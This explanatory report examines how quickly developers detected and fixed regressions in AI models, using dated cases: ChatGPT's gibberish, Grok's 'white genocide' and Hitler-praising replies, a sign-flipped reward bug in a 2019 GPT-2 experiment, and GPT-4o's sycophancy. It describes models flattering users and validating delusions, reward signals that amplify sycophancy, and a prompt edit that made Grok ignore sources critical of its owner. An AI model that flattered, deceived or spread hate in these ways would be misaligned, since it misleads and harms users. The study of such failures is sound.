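# How quickly AI model update failures are detected, and how this depends on the visibility of their symptoms

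## What counts as the onset, detection and fix of a model regression?

A regression is a change for the worse in a system's behaviour caused by the developer's own update, bug or prompt edit. For example, a model may start writing nonsense, flattering people or making more mistakes in code. AI companies keep changing their public models after release, and users usually get the new version without asking for it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly the model's first year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Anthropic continually revises Claude, and xAI does the same with Grok. Most updates improve something, but occasionally one makes the model worse.

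How long a regression lasts depends partly on how soon the developer notices it. Obvious faults seem likely to be noticed in hours and subtle ones in weeks, and the documented cases from 2019 to 2026 allow a rough test of that idea. The test needs dates, but people who write about incidents choose different start and end points when they measure how long things took.

### Where an update can go wrong

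A chatbot's replies depend on several things its developer can change, including the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. OpenAI describes updating the weights by showing the model good example answers and then applying reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal scores the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the signal gives high scores to bad responses, training makes those more likely too.

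The developer can also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. An edit needs no training and takes effect almost at once, whether it improves the model's behavior or makes it worse.

The serving stack is the hardware and software that run a model and deliver its answers. Errors in this layer can produce nonsense even when the model's weights are sound. This happened to ChatGPT in February 2024, when low-level code gave wrong results on certain configurations of graphics chips (OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT*, 2024). *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) divides the layer further, sorting 156 severe incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the program that computes the model's output) and operations.

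The last possible source of a regression is the product around the model, including its default settings and the code that decides how much of a conversation the model sees. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about the company's coding assistant to a default setting, a bug in the handling of stored reasoning, and a line in the system prompt. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected. "Claude got worse" can therefore be true of one product even when the model's weights have not changed.

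Deciding whether a model has become worse sometimes requires judgement, too. The default setting in that case increased speed but somewhat reduced quality, and Anthropic decided only afterwards that this was the wrong tradeoff.

Researchers who compare model versions use "regression" more narrowly. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) counts only a strict loss of earlier capability between versions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) works question by question: a "negative flip" is a question that the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model loses:

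negative flip rate = (questions the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) ÷ (questions the old model got right)

An upgrade can have many negative flips and still be an improvement. In one test where models judged search results, moving from Meta's Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, but moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. The regressions that make news are broader. They show up in a live product or a training run, and they can affect tone or manner as much as ability. An outage, in which the model gives no answer, is a different kind of failure.

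Developers have several ways to look for regressions before release. An evaluation is a fixed set of tasks for scoring a model's behaviour or ability. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluations can expose a change in behaviour before it reaches users. In an A/B test, some users get the new version, and the developer compares their responses with those of users on the old one. At OpenAI, experienced staff also chat with each new model and judge how it feels to use.

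If a faulty version is released anyway, the developer can roll back to the previous version. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined severe incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. Engineers ended 15.2% of them by rollback and only 7.6% by fixing code, since undoing a change is quicker than repairing it.

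### The timeline of an incident

Six moments matter in a regression. Onset is when the faulty change first affects outputs or training. The first outside report is the earliest complaint from a user or journalist. Detection is when the developer recognises that something is wrong, whether or not it knows why. Three moments follow detection: diagnosis, when the developer identifies the cause; first mitigation, which reduces the damage and often comes before diagnosis; and full repair, which ends the fault for every user.

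An invented example shows how much room this leaves for different descriptions of one event.

| Time | Event | Hours since onset |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Onset: the new version starts answering users | 0 |
| Monday 10:00 | First outside report: a user posts a screenshot | 1 |
| Monday 11:00 | Detection: an engineer sees that the replies are wrong | 2 |
| Monday 17:00 | First mitigation: a prompt edit suppresses most bad replies | 8 |
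| Tuesday 15:00 | Cause identified: engineers trace the fault to one change | 30 |
| Thursday 09:00 | Full repair: the rollback reaches the last user | 72 |

The detection lag, from onset to detection, is 2 hours. The diagnosis lag, from detection to identifying the cause, is 28 hours, and the repair lag, from then to the end of the fault, is 42 hours. The total duration is 72 hours, and published accounts often give only this figure. The company can say it caught the problem in two hours and a newspaper can report that it took three days to fix, and both would be accurate. But comparing the company's figure for this incident with the newspaper's figure for another would be comparing a detection lag with a total duration.

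A new version may reach users over a day or more, as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did in April 2025, so onset has to mean when the first users are affected, not when the rollout finishes. A developer can also roll back an update before it understands what went wrong. The diagnosis and repair lags then can't be cleanly separated, and the only usable figure after detection is the time to full repair.

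Detection can be hard to date. Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual complaints. Because a developer can start investigating before it recognises a fault, it is fairer to give detection as a range, from the day the developer started to look to the day it accepted that something had broken.

Engineers who run large websites have measured such intervals for years, but their definitions fit outages better than regressions. In O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, an engineer at Microsoft's cloud service Azure measures "time to detect" from when the damage first becomes visible to the customer. That is almost the same moment as the onset when a server crashes, but it may come weeks after the onset when a model becomes slightly worse at arithmetic. If no customer can see the damage,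 there is no starting point to measure from. Measuring from the first affected output avoids this problem.

In *Incident Metrics*, the software company GitLab measures recovery time from the start of customer impact, but if nobody recorded the start, it uses the time at which staff declared the incident. This substitution causes the largest error for the faults that people were slowest to notice. In the invented example, with a declaration at 11:00 on Monday, it would leave out two of the 72 hours. For a fault that ran unnoticed for three weeks and then took a day to fix, the recorded recovery time would be one day instead of 22.

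The end point also depends on the definition. Azure and GitLab both end their measurement at mitigation, so a team that considered the Monday evening prompt edit sufficient would record eight hours for the invented incident.

### How easy a fault is to see

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) uses the software engineering term "silent bug" for wrong behaviour that comes without a crash or an error message. By that definition, a chatbot that answers in gibberish has a silent bug, because the program runs normally and returns its text on time. An automatic monitor may miss such a bug even when it is obvious to the first person who reads the output. Chen and colleagues call this kind of failure "invalid inference". It was the main symptom in 14.5% of the severe incidents, and it was often users who noticed it.

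Salience is how readily a person can recognise one affected output as wrong without comparing it with others. A simple way to judge it is to imagine showing an ordinary user a single reply and its prompt, and asking whether anything is wrong. The user would immediately notice a string of meaningless words, but probably not a compliment that is slightly too warm, since people sometimes deserve compliments.

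Three other properties are easy to run together with salience.

Prevalence is the share of outputs, sessions or training episodes that a fault affects. A fault may make one reply in ten thousand unreadable, or shift every reply too slightly for any single reader to notice. Severity is the harm done. A plausible but wrong drug dose is far more dangerous than a paragraph of nonsense and far harder to spot. Outputs also differ in how public they are. A bot that posts its replies on a social network has thousands of onlookers, whereas a private chat usually has one reader. Any of these three factors might speed up detection, so fast detection does not by itself show that visible symptoms were the cause. The OECD's reporting framework has separate entries for severity and breadth of deployment, but none for how visible the fault was (Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting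 framework for AI incidents*).

Regressions fall into three rough classes by salience:

- A conspicuous regression is one that an ordinary user can recognise from a single output, such as gibberish or an unprompted lecture on an unrelated subject.
- A subtle regression becomes apparent only over many outputs or by comparison with how the model used to behave. Mild flattery belongs here, and so does a coding assistant that has grown forgetful.
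- A silent fault shows no sign in ordinary use, and only a check aimed at it will find it. A training bug that let the reward signal depend on text it should have ignored could be of this kind, if the finished model behaved normally.

The line between conspicuous and subtle faults is not sharp. An experienced programmer may see at a glance that code is poor when a beginner would accept it, and a fault can be subtle in most replies and obvious in a few. Faults must be classified by what a typical bad output looked like, regardless of when they were detected. Otherwise, a fault might be called conspicuous because people caught it within hours, which would make the argument circular.

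### What the published accounts can support

Most of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from the company that caused them. Only the developer has the deployment records and internal messages that show when a regression began or was detected. It also chooses which incidents to write up and has an interest in looking alert. The dates may still be accurate, and some of the accounts are embarrassingly frank, but outsiders can check few of the dates, mainly where users posted dated examples of bad outputs.

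Short notices on status pages give even less detail. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, collected 5,868 incidents in which AI services and the infrastructure around them failed, and found that 95% of vendors' status reports left out the root cause. Wu dates each incident from the earliest reported start, which may be a time the vendor reconstructed later or the time of its first notice that it was investigating. The time of that notice is closer to the detection than to the onset. Recorded end times are no more reliable. Nash (2022), in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*, drew on 1,856 public reports from 610 organisations and cautions that an incident the company has publicly closed may still be open internally. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, lets customers correct recorded times because staff sometimes declare an incident late or forget to close it.

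Early accounts of a regression can change. On 9 September 2025, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported two separate faults behind a decline in Claude's answers, while the company continued to investigate further complaints. Eight days later, Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reported three. Where versions differ, the later and fuller one normally deserves more weight, though the earlier one is better evidence of what the company knew at the time.

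Official reporting schemes would not fill the gap as they stand. The OECD framework (Perset et al.) has 29 entries, and the only date among them is an optional one for the "first known occurrence". It has no field for when the developer noticed the fault or when the fault ended.

A handful of AI incidents with uneven dates is better read case by case than averaged. Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE* used simulations at Google to show that mean recovery times are a poor basis for making decisions or spotting trends.

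Many of those dates are precise only to the day, which matters more for short lags than for long ones. If onset and detection fall on calendar dates *n* days apart, the true lag is between *n* − 1 and *n* + 1 days. A recorded lag of 30 days therefore means 29 to 31 days, which is precise enough here, but a recorded lag of one day could mean anything from a few minutes to almost 48 hours. For the ChatGPT fault of February 2024, OpenAI logged the start of its investigation to the minute but gave the onset only as 20 February, so the detection lag was at most about a day and may have been far less.

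When a date is missing, other evidence can still put a bound on the detection lag. If the onset date is unknown, the regression must have begun by the date of the earliest dated example of a bad output, which gives a minimum lag. If the developer never stated when it noticed the problem, it must have known by its first public acknowledgement or a deliberate fix, which gives a maximum. An accidental fix gives no maximum, because a new version may replace a faulty one before anybody notices the fault.

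## How quickly were gibberish, off-topic claims and explicit text caught?

Four faults between 2019 and 2025 produced text that almost anyone would recognise as wrong from a single example. ChatGPT wrote nonsense. Grok brought up "white genocide" in answers about baseball, and two months later it praised Hitler. An experimental OpenAI model continued innocent stories with sexually explicit text. If conspicuous symptoms speed up detection, these faults should have been caught quickly. None of the developers published an exact detection lag, but the times they did publish put rough limits on the lag for three of the four faults.

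### ChatGPT's nonsense, February 2024

ChatGPT began returning gibberish on the afternoon of Tuesday 20 February 2024, according to VentureBeat (2024). Some replies mixed Spanish and English unintelligibly, and others contained made-up words. One user quoted in Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night* described answers that began normally and then became incoherent. ChatGPT sometimes repeated one phrase until it filled the screen.

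A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each identified by a number. To write a reply, the model calculates how probable each possible next token is, and the software picks one partly at random. OpenAI found that a change meant to improve the user experience had introduced the bug in the step that chooses these numbers. The faulty low-level code, known as inference kernels, produced numbers that were only slightly wrong, but neighbouring numbers can stand for unrelated words. The model predicts each token from the text so far, including any wrong tokens, which would explain why some replies got worse as they went on.

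OpenAI posted its first notice at 23:40 UTC, or 3:40 p.m. in California. It was investigating "reports of unexpected responses", so users had apparently reported the problem. OpenAI has not published the hour the faulty change went live. If VentureBeat's "afternoon" is Pacific time, like the other times in its article, the gibberish appeared after noon and OpenAI noticed within 3 hours and 40 minutes. If it is Eastern time, the limit is 6 hours and 40 minutes. Both limits are approximate because some users may have seen the gibberish earlier without posting about it.

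At 23:47, seven minutes after the first notice, OpenAI said it had identified the issue and was working on a fix. That is very quick for a diagnosis, so the engineers had probably started before they posted anything, and "identified" may have meant only that they knew which change was to blame. The explanation about kernels came 25 hours later. At 00:59 OpenAI said it was still monitoring the situation.

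It is harder to tell when the fault ended. OpenAI's status page now lists the resolution at 07:14 UTC on Wednesday, 7 hours and 34 minutes after the first notice. Gizmodo reported it as 11:14 a.m. Eastern time (16:14 UTC), exactly nine hours later and 16 hours and 34 minutes after the first notice. The other entries agree once converted, so a general mix-up over time zones can't explain the difference. Gizmodo's 6:40 p.m. and 7:59 p.m. match 23:40 and 00:59 UTC. A copy of OpenAI's explanation on an Italian mailing list, Nexa (2024), also gives a Pacific time within a minute of the one on the current page.

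This could have happened in at least two ways. In California, 07:14 UTC was 11:14 p.m. on Tuesday, so a reporter could have copied "11:14" but got both a.m./p.m. and the time zone wrong. That would be two mistakes in an article that converted its other times correctly. Alternatively, the entry may have changed when OpenAI moved its incident records from the address shown in the Nexa copy. Users were still complaining early on Wednesday morning, and ChatGPT's account on X announced at 10:30 a.m. Pacific that the service "should be back and operational". Both facts fit the later time slightly better, but neither rules out the earlier one.

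The discrepancy therefore remains open, and the best available estimate of the time from first notice to resolution is roughly 7.5 to 16.5 hours. Even the lower figure is longer than the estimated detection lag, so OpenAI seems to have spent more time confirming that the gibberish had stopped than detecting it.

### Grok's off-topic replies, May 2025

Anyone on X, the social network that xAI owns, can tag @grok in a post and receive a public reply. On Wednesday 14 May 2025, many of those replies were off-topic. Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that when one user asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate, Grok discussed "white genocide" in South Africa without mentioning baseball. The phrase refers to an unfounded claim that white farmers there are victims of a racial extermination campaign.

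xAI blamed an edit to the system prompt. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, the company dated the edit to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and called it unauthorised. Whoever made it had bypassed the usual code review and instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. (The statement has "PST", although California was on summer time. Newsday took it to mean local time, and a literal reading would move the onset only one hour later.)

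Golbeck, a professor at the University of Maryland, found that the subject came up in Grok's answers whatever the question was. In an interview carried by Euronews (2025), Golbeck suggested that somebody had hard-coded the answer and mistakenly made it appear far more often than planned. If that is right, the mistake exposed the edit. The same answer to a question about South African farms would have been on topic, and only a reader who knew Grok's earlier answers would have had reason to suspect anything.

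An earlier edit to Grok's prompt had a less obvious symptom, a missing name. In February 2025, somebody at xAI told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, the company's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Czopek reports that users found the instruction by asking Grok for its "thought process", and an xAI engineer wrote that the company reverted the change as soon as users pointed it out. No start time has been published for the change, so its detection lag can't be compared with those of other cases.

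In May, users noticed the strange answers within hours. They spotted them on Wednesday afternoon, according to CNBC (2025), whose reporters reproduced the answers from several accounts. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Short-Circuits With ‘White Genocide’ Rants* said the replies had gone on "since at least yesterday". If the article appeared on Wednesday, that would mean they began by Tuesday, before the edit that xAI blamed. No other report supports such an early start, and the phrase is too vague to outweigh a stated time.

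Reports of when the replies stopped do not quite agree:

- 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) put the episode at "a few hours" on Wednesday.
- Harici's *Grok AI repeatedly cites ‘white genocide’ in South Africa* described the error as apparently corrected by Wednesday afternoon.
- CNBC found by Thursday morning that Grok had changed its answer to questions about its instructions.
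- Euronews reported that the replies seemed to have stopped spreading by Thursday.

The last two reports show only that the fault was over by Thursday, so all four are compatible with an end on Wednesday. Measured from 3:15 a.m. Pacific, the fault lasted a little under 6 hours if it was repaired at noon Eastern on Wednesday, and almost 30 hours if it was repaired at noon Eastern on Thursday. The lower half of that range is more likely, since two reports place the end on Wednesday.

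xAI gave no time for its own detection. However, The Daily Beast found that most of the offending posts had disappeared by Wednesday afternoon, and somebody must have recognised the problem in order to delete them. That puts the detection lag at no more than about half a day. For much of that time it was night or early morning on the US west coast.

xAI took much longer to explain the problem publicly than to fix it. It ignored reporters' questions for over a day and posted its explanation late on Thursday, more than a day and a half after the edit, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Measuring xAI's response by its first public statement would make it look several times slower than it was.

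xAI promised three repairs to its procedures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review. It would also set up a monitoring team, on duty around the clock, for bad answers that its automated systems missed. The last promise suggests that nobody had been assigned to watch Grok's replies overnight.

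In mid-May Grok also said it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had killed six million Jews. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025), a letter from US lawmakers, refers to an xAI statement that linked this comment to an unauthorised modification. But The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not made clear whether the edit of 14 May was responsible. If it was, the same edit caused both the off-topic "white genocide" replies, which users noticed the same day, and the Holocaust comment, which drew press coverage by 16 May. The fault as a whole would then have ended later than the "white genocide" replies did.

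### Grok's praise of Hitler, July 2025

On Tuesday 8 July 2025, Grok recommended Adolf Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's *Update on where has @grok been & what happened on July 8th* (2025) attributes this to an update to code upstream of the Grok account, which added a set of old instructions to the bot's prompt at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The language model had not changed.

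xAI's staff ran ablations to find the harmful lines, removing or varying parts of the instructions and checking whether the bad behaviour persisted. They blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging. Together, these lines made Grok go along with whatever was already in a thread, so its replies tended to be hateful when earlier posts were.

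xAI observed the bad replies "on the morning of July 8" and began to investigate. Even if "morning" covers everything from midnight to noon, the detection lag was between 1 and 13 hours, and it was probably in the upper half of that range. The fault may also have produced few extreme posts overnight, because it needed a hostile thread to bring it out. In May xAI had promised to have people watching Grok at all hours. Its account of July mentions monitoring by technical staff and feedback from X users, but not which of them noticed first.

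Grok stayed online for at least three hours after detection. xAI switched off its replies on X at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific (6:13 p.m. Eastern), citing "increased abusive usage". Many users had discovered the fault by then, and some were provoking it on purpose. The shutdown came 16 hours and 13 minutes after the update, which matches the "16 hrs" in xAI's statement. Some newspapers placed it in the evening, which is consistent with the Eastern time. Grok's account posted a first official acknowledgement at about 7 p.m. Eastern, according to Czopek. In the post, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI said it had been "made aware" of the content and thanked X's users for helping it identify problems quickly.

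xAI ended the harm by switching Grok off before the repair was complete. For the permanent fix, it deleted the old instructions and then tested Grok on simulations of the threads that had triggered the behavior. xAI published its apology and explanation late on Friday night (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025), more than three days after the shutdown.

The 16-hour figure depends on xAI's choice of starting point, and xAI had made other changes before the update of 7 July. On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". The next day, a Grok reply mentioned "pervasive ideological biases" in Hollywood, and when another user pressed for the group responsible, the reply was "Jewish executives", according to Fast Company (2025). *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’* (Ha, 2025) covered these replies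 on 6 July, a day before the update that xAI blames. The same day, xAI uploaded a new prompt to GitHub that included an instruction not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided that they were well substantiated (The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*).

The choice of onset changes the total duration a great deal:

| Possible onset (Pacific time) | Time until xAI switched Grok off |
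|---|---|
| Friday 4 July: Musk announces an improved Grok | a little over 4 days |
| Saturday 5 July: the exchange about Hollywood begins | about 2.5 to 3.5 days |
| Sunday 6 July: the "politically incorrect" line appears on GitHub | about 1.5 to 2.5 days |
| Monday 7 July, 11 p.m.: the update adds old instructions | 16 hours 13 minutes |

There is a reasonable case for a date earlier than 7 July. eWeek pointed out that in June Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" of the media antisemitic, so its answers had clearly shifted by the first weekend of July. MobileSyrup (2025) quotes more replies of this kind, including one dated 7 July. On the morning of 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) already reported that the new prompt had led users to accuse Grok of a rightward tilt. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the "politically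 incorrect" line that day, which suggests that the company suspected the line at the time. The lawmakers' letter also asks about an update on 4 July.

Press accounts place the praise of Hitler on 8 July, after the late-night update, which supports xAI's date. The company's ablations also pointed to the old instructions. However, outsiders can't repeat the ablations, and xAI had an obvious interest in blaming a short-lived accident rather than a deliberate change of direction.

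There were most likely two changes. The first, over the holiday weekend, made Grok's politics more partisan and led it to repeat an old antisemitic trope. The second, on Monday night, made it echo extremists. xAI's figure of 16 hours is a fair estimate of how long the second change lasted. The first lasted at least two days before the company withdrew any part of it, although journalists had described its effects by Sunday. The response may have been slower because the symptoms were less obvious. It may also have been slower because Musk had asked for a less "politically correct" chatbot, so people at xAI could have read the Hollywood answers and seen nothing they wanted to fix.

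### An experimental model's explicit text, 2019

The oldest of the four faults never reached the public. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful style. Human labellers picked the most positive of four possible continuations. The researchers used these choices to build a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people would like a piece of text. They then used reinforcement learning to make GPT-2 produce continuations that the reward model scored highly.

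A model trained only to please the scorer soon stops writing sensible English, because odd strings of words can earn high scores. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here *x* is the passage, *y* the continuation and *r* the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability of the continuation under the model in training, and ρ(y|x) is its probability under the original model. The logarithm is large when the continuation is much more likely under the new model than under the original, and β sets how much weight the logarithm has. The average of the logarithm over the new model's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

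A programmer reorganising the code then accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. An example with invented scores shows why the second flip mattered. Training favours the continuation with the highest number in each column.

| Continuation | Correct reward: *r* − penalty | Everything reversed: −*r* + penalty | With the second flip: −*r* − penalty |
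|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and fluent (*r* = 2, penalty = 0.5) | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Explicit and fluent (*r* = −3, penalty = 0.5) | −3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Gibberish (*r* = −3, penalty = 5) | −8 | 8 | −2 |

Reversing everything turns the penalty for strange text into a bonus, so the model would produce gibberish. The second flip turned the bonus back into a penalty, so training favoured the natural English continuations that people would like least. The labellers' instructions told them to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening.

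The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only when the run had finished. They didn't publish the times, so how long detection took is unknown. The model was learning explicit text early in the run, so the fault probably went unnoticed for most of it.

This happened even though a single sample would have revealed the fault. Such a symptom takes seconds to recognise, so the rest of the detection lag is the time before somebody looks at an affected output, which has little to do with how shocking the output is. The two Grok faults fit this explanation, since both changes took effect late at night or before dawn in California and word of the bad replies spread in the daytime. ChatGPT's nonsense appeared while people were at work, and OpenAI had posted a notice before 4 p.m. Pacific. If a fault is rare, it may also take a while for anybody to see a bad output,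 as with the stray foreign characters that appeared in a few of Claude's replies in 2025.

Someone who sees a failure must also be able to raise the alarm. Ziegler and colleagues suggested copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a factory worker halt the production line, so that any labeller could stop a training run that had gone wrong. Their suggestion implies that labellers could see the explicit text while the researchers slept. In what the paper calls "online" training, people rated the model's latest outputs throughout the run. Labellers who saw explicit text during such a run would have given it low ratings, as instructed, and because the sign was reversed, those ratings would have encouraged more of it.

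Some of the same project's labellers did careless work. This problem was less visible, because a drop in the quality of their ratings produced no obviously bad sentences. Ziegler and colleagues report that they often missed such drops until a training run was over, and sometimes until well after.

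## How long did changes in flattery and word choice last?

A single compliment or mention of a goblin from a chatbot isn't a fault, but updates to OpenAI's models made both too common. In April 2025, a new version of GPT-4o flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within a week. From November 2025, the company's GPT-5 models used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often, and OpenAI took about four months to find out why.

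### Excessive flattery, April 2025

OpenAI rolled out the updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised bad ideas, and OpenAI later admitted that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

Users complained right away. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, recounts how one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. In another exchange, ChatGPT said a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick was genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it (VentureBeat, 2025). When a user pretended to have paranoid delusions, ChatGPT praised them for thinking clearly.

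After watching usage and feedback for two days, OpenAI accepted by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers didn't want to destabilise the service. CEO Sam Altman announced on Tuesday afternoon that free users had the old version back, according to Fortune. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reports that everyone had it by late Tuesday.

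The detection lag was therefore about three days and the total duration about five, each accurate to within a day. Diagnosis was quick too. Staff met on Monday to look for the cause, and by Tuesday OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had attributed the problem to an excessive focus on short-term user feedback.

OpenAI may have detected the flattery in less than three days. When the update came out, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that it had improved ChatGPT's personality but admitted that it still "glazes too much", slang for flattering people. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported the remark on 26 April. So Altman knew about the flattery almost from the start, even if the company didn't treat it as a serious fault until Sunday.

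However, five days may be too short for the total duration, because it covers only the extreme flattery, and a milder form lasted more than four months. The rollback replaced the faulty version, known internally as HH, with a version from late March called GG. On Sunday, by the date in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025), Altman wrote that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG anyway because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. GG remained ChatGPT's default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with the less flattering GPT-5.

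OpenAI had recognised the milder flattery by 27 April, about a month after GG's release. It may have had an earlier hint in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails, but it isn't clear which update had prompted them. OpenAI knowingly tolerated GG's flattery for the remaining three months or more.

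GG and HH are close to a natural experiment because they show the same symptom at two strengths. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the stronger case, HH, and up to a month to recognise the weaker one, GG. The comparison isn't clean, because the uproar over HH may have drawn attention to GG as well. But the difference fits a remark by Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted by VentureBeat, that people were discussing sycophancy only because GPT-4o was so bad at it, which implies that skilful flattery would have been harder to detect.

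### How thumbs-up ratings tipped the balance

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment.

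An example with invented scores shows how this can happen even if the main signal itself stays the same.

| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total with weights of 80% and 20% | Total with weights of 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The candid reply scores higher on the main signal throughout. But when that signal counts for only 60% of the total, the flattering reply has a slightly higher total score.

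A slight lead can be enough, because training magnifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed an idealised form of reinforcement learning in which the trained model gives each reply *y* to a prompt *x* with probability

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(k · r(x, y))

Here ρ is the probability under the original model, *r* is the reward, and *k* measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. *k* is the inverse of β, the penalty weight in the 2019 flipped-sign experiment. In the example, the flattering reply's reward is 0.04 higher. If *k* is 50, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(50 × 0.04), or about 7.4. A model that used to choose the flattering reply half the time would now choose it 88% of the time.

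Shapira and colleagues also checked how often real reward models favour agreement over accuracy. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a reply, and collected 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several responses, having more responses to choose from increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The problem is evidently common, though OpenAI's reward models may behave differently.

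### What the checks before launch found

OpenAI put the update through its usual checks, and only one of them gave any warning.

| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good, including the evaluations of behaviour |
| Safety evaluations, mostly about malicious users and high-stakes topics | HH was among the highest-scoring candidates |
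| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some testers felt that the model was "slightly off" |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation, although its published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

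Accounts differ on how clearly the testers described the problem. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. If the employees are right, some of OpenAI's staff had detected the fault before onset, but the company did not act on their judgement until Sunday.

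OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good scores and released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it. It later called that the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some updates early and give direct feedback.

### Why user approval was misleading

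An A/B test can normally catch a bad update because people give worse replies fewer thumbs-ups and come back less often. Flattery can raise both measures. In an experiment described in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), sycophantic answers raised participants' ratings of response quality by 0.38 points and their stated likelihood of returning by 0.51 points. The same answers raised participants' belief that they were in the right by 1.08 points, and people who have become surer of themselves have little reason to press thumbs-down.

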